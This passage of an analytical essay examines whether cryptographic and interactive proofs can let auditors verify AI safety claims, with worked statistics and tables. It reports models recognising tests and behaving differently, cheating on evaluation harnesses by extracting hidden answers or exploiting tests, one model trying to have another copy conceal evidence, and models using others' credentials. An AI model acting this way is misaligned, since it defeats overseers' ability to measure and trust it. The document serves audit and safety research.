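5. The proof's tolerance is small enough for the harm at stake.

If all five premises hold, the protocols for measuring a fixed model let an auditor check the claim even if the company is lying. The theorems prove only this last step, so each premise needs its own evidence. The table shows where the argument first fails for six properties people would like to certify.

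| Property | What the auditor would have to verify | Where the argument first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a defined task | The share of right answers | Nowhere, if the auditor has its own fresh labelled examples |
| Low rate of harmful answers | The share of answers that a judge finds harmful | Tolerance: judges disagree, and the worst harms are rare |
| No planted flaw | Agreement with a clean model on every input | Sampling: random inputs almost never contain the trigger |
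| Honesty | Agreement between the model's statements and its beliefs | Scoring: nobody can reliably read the beliefs |
| No hidden goals | What the model would do if it expected to get away with it | Same behaviour: the model may recognise the audit |
| Good behaviour in new situations | Answers to questions that nobody has asked yet | Sampling: the population does not exist yet |

### Properties without a score

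An auditor with an answer key can score whether a model's answers are truthful, meaning that they match the facts. An answer is honest if it matches what the model believes, so a model that repeats a common mistake can still be honest. Scoring honesty would therefore require reading the model's beliefs from its internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer.

Even simpler internal states are hard to read. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs that a model treats a prompt as a test. In each of six models with public weights, they found a direction in the activations that separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random test prompt above a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5, and a measure that scores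 0.7 ranks 30% of pairs wrongly. They also compared the reading along this direction with whether the model's own text mentioned a test. The correlation across prompts stayed below 0.19, and in most of the models it was no higher than for a random direction. A company could commit to its weights and prove such a reading cryptographically, but the proof would not show that the reading measures what the model believes.

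The absence of a planted flaw can be stated precisely, for example as the claim that no 100-bit input makes the model output a forbidden string, but it is hard to prove because it covers every input. If a program can recognise the forbidden strings, Shamir's theorem provides an interactive proof, though the honest prover in the known protocol has to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. A general proof system with an efficient prover is very unlikely to exist, because a buyer could run both the prover and the verifier and detect flaws efficiently by checking whether the proof succeeds. The 2022 result on undetectable flaws rules out such a detector for the models it covers.

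A developer that kept records of the training could also prove that it ran the declared program on committed data, with random numbers from a public lottery. This proof would rule out tampering with the weights, but it would not detect flaws that came in through the data.

### Three time horizons for one model

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate on METR's test harness than any other public model METR had evaluated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The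 model's measured time horizon depends on how METR counts these runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A protocol could certify any of them equally well, because soundness concerns only whether the company applied the agreed rule correctly. A company advertising its model's abilities would prefer the last rule, and one trying to stay below a danger threshold would prefer the first. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* requires fixing the rule before selecting the questions, which prevents a company from changing it after seeing the results, but someone still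 has to choose a good rule.

A prover also couldn't have narrowed the intervals much, because delegation reduces the amount of scoring and METR was short of tasks to score. When METR discarded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

Careful people can disagree about whether a run involved cheating. The forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes runs by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 that an automatic grader had marked as cheating. The author first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its solutions sounded legitimate, but then found that the numbers in the code differed from those in the account. If the owner's judges and the auditor's judges disagree like this on even 2% of runs, the tolerance gap must exceed four percentage points.

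### Whose conversations the auditor samples

The clinic that buys a classifier has its own patients' records, but an auditor of a chatbot usually has no conversations to test because the company holds them all. A sample that the company selects isn't guaranteed to be representative. The auditor would need a random sample from another source, such as users who agree to share their conversations, or a way to check that the company's log is complete.

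Before a model is released, there are no conversations from its deployment to examine. One substitute, described in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, is to feed earlier conversations to the candidate model and measure how often it misbehaves. The paper reports that in a study of GPT-5.4, these replays correctly predicted whether a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, for types whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A baseline of deliberately challenging prompts was right 54% of the time.

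These are a company's forecasts about its own model, but an auditor with its own sample of conversations could score the replays and get a guarantee for the population those conversations came from. The guarantee would cover the kinds of things people asked an older model. A new model that can work alone for days will get tasks nobody gave its predecessor, and a sample of past conversations can't guarantee how it behaves on those. The auditor can repeat the check as new conversations come in, but this would catch a problem only after it has started.

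### Models that recognise a test

The protocols treat the model as a single fixed function. A network with fixed weights satisfies this condition, but its input includes clues about whether a conversation is a test. A commitment to the weights therefore doesn't prevent the network from answering differently when a situation looks staged than when it looks real.

In query delegation, the company cannot pick out the hidden checks because they come from the same population as everything else on the list. Tests of language models are easier to distinguish from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Properly hidden checks would give an AUROC of 0.5, but the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The experiment measured whether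 models can recognize tests when asked, not whether they act on that ability unprompted.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, stated in March 2026 that awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

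Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a more direct comparison that appeared in November 2026. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in the models' reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

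The model's success rate depended heavily on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded in 61.3% of runs where it guessed the purpose correctly and in 22.8% of runs where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Although the test cases only approximately matched real ones, an auditor could have certified any of these test scores to within one point and still been wrong about real use by ten points or more.

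The error can also go the other way. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The rates for the previous version, Fable 5.1, were 57% and 53%. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic found test awareness shaping a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but said little about how the choices changed. An auditor who knows neither the size nor the direction of the effect cannot correct for it.

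The auditor can avoid the problem by choosing which conversations to check after they have taken place. The model then has no clue that a conversation will be checked, so the checks are as well hidden as in query delegation. The company could publish a hash of each day's log so that it cannot rewrite entries later. These checks give a sound estimate of how the model has behaved so far, but they come after any harm has happened and cover only situations that have occurred.

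Hidden goals are the hardest case, because a model would show them only when it expected to get away with pursuing them. GPT-5.6 Sol's overt misbehaviour partly reassured METR, since it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR adds that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. We would expect a clean audit both from a model without hidden goals and from one that hides them well, and a proof can distinguish the two only if some score differs between them.

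### Failures rarer than one in a million

Suppose a company claims that its model gives dangerous help in fewer than one conversation in a million. If the true rate is p, then n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this probability to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

For p = 10⁻⁶, the auditor needs 2,995,731 trials without a single failure. At five minutes each, judging them would take one person about 125 working years. A model whose true failure rate is one in ten million, ten times lower than the claim, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once and so failing the test. If the auditor allows one failure, the test needs about 4.7 million trials.

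A prover can't reduce this work much if the auditor has to score answers itself, because when the failure rate is near zero, an auditor working alone already needs only about 1/g scores, where g is the tolerance gap. Suppose the model fails on one random input in a million and the company answers as if it never failed. The auditor can tell this model from a flawless one only if it scores one of the failures. To accept a flawless model 95% of the time and this one at most 5% of the time, it has to find a failure at least 90% of the time, which takes at least 900,000 scored answers. So the prover can reduce the three million scores by a factor of about three at most, even under hardness assumptions.

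If a program does the scoring, the auditor doesn't have to score any answers. The company can commit to the model's weights, run the model on three million generated questions chosen by a lottery draw, and prove cryptographically that the program flagged none of the answers. But the proof relies on a hardness assumption, takes the company far more computation than running the model, and covers only harms that a program can recognise. If the questions have to come from real users, the auditor still needs to collect on the order of a million of them.

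Knowing where failures occur saves many more trials than a proof does. Suppose a model can give dangerous help only in conversations about pathogens, which make up one conversation in 10,000. An overall failure rate of one in a million then means a 1% rate in those conversations, which the auditor can rule out with 299 failure-free trials drawn from them. This works only if no failures occur in other conversations, and checking that would again take millions of trials.

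Another way to find rare failures is to search for them deliberately. Infobae reports that OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power for this, and that they have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. A single example refutes the claim that a model never does something, and a competing prover could supply that example. However, one example does not show how often the behaviour occurs, and a search that finds nothing does not set an upper limit on the rate.

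Even a verified failure rate may be too high. At one failure per million conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day has about 100 failures daily. That might be acceptable for rude answers but not for instructions on making a weapon. A low failure rate also may not protect against a model that would disable its own monitoring, because it would only have to succeed once.

### Flaws that nobody planted

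Mitigation doesn't need the trigger to turn up in a sample, because it corrects the answer to whichever input the flaw affects. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues cover any flaw in a model that is accurate on average, including a bad aim that it acquired in training. Recognising a test would not help the model either, since each of the mitigator's queries, taken alone, looks like an ordinary input. (A model that remembered earlier queries might notice that they were related, but the theorems treat it as a function without memory.)

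It is hard to define a clean model. Mitigation takes away the developer's choice of model, but it doesn't remove a tendency that all training runs share. If the user defines clean models as those that honest training would produce, and ordinary training often rewards cheating on tests, a clean model will cheat too. This cannot happen in the theorems, because the true labels follow a simple pattern that determines the clean answers. Nobody knows such a pattern for acting in a user's interest.

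The method must also work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, random questions. The hospital could do this by extending a straight line, but there is no known way to reconstruct good advice for one person from replies to unrelated requests. Asking the same question in several wordings does not reliably help, because the wordings stay close to the original and a single flaw can affect all of them. Randomized smoothing fails for the same reason.

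Finally, a model's aim may be visible only across many actions. A mitigator that keeps each prediction within a margin δ of the clean one still allows 10,000 small errors in the same direction. Only the version of the mitigator for linear functions with symmetric noise removes this bias on average. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real systems.

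### Statistical claims in safety cases and audits

Companies can certify alignment one claim at a time. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, consists of separate claims, each with its own evidence. Li and colleagues describe evaluations as the primary evidence for safety cases across the industry, so many of these claims already rest on measured rates.

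Outside audits have a similar structure. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing four claims. The protocols could handle part of each claim.

| Apollo's claim | What a proof could cover | What needs other evidence |
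|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | The share of training episodes in which subversion earned a reward | Whether the model learned it in some other way |
| Strong evaluations do not elicit subversion | The results of the evaluations on a fixed model | Whether the evaluations are strong and realistic |
| Models have not attempted subversion in internal use | An upper limit on the share of logged sessions with an attempt | Whether the log is complete, and whether rarer attempts occurred |
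| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | The share of known examples that the monitoring catches | Whether real subversion would resemble the examples |

These proofs can save a reviewer a lot of time on the statistical parts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). Suppose a reviewer is checking a claimed rate of reward hacking with a tolerance gap of one point, and needs five minutes per transcript. With the numbers from the helpfulness example, the company's help would cut the reviewer's work from about three years to about three weeks. The protocol requires a larger sample, but transcripts are easy to draw from a log.

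The company would have to score about 350,000 transcripts, so it would probably use a model as the judge. For a gap of one point, that model and the human reviewer must disagree on fewer than one transcript in 200. That much agreement is realistic on a question such as whether an agent ran a forbidden command, but unlikely on whether it was manipulative. When a question can be answered mechanically, all four assessors could also check the same set of scores. They would need a new set after each update because, as *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* points out, a change to the model, the question generator or the scoring rule creates a new claim.

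Proofs could also help with confidentiality. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence behind its conclusions. If a program scores the transcripts, the company could publish the resulting rate with a zero-knowledge proof that it is correct for a committed log, and outsiders could check the proof without seeing any transcripts. They would still have to trust someone to confirm that the log is complete, which assessors working inside the company could do.
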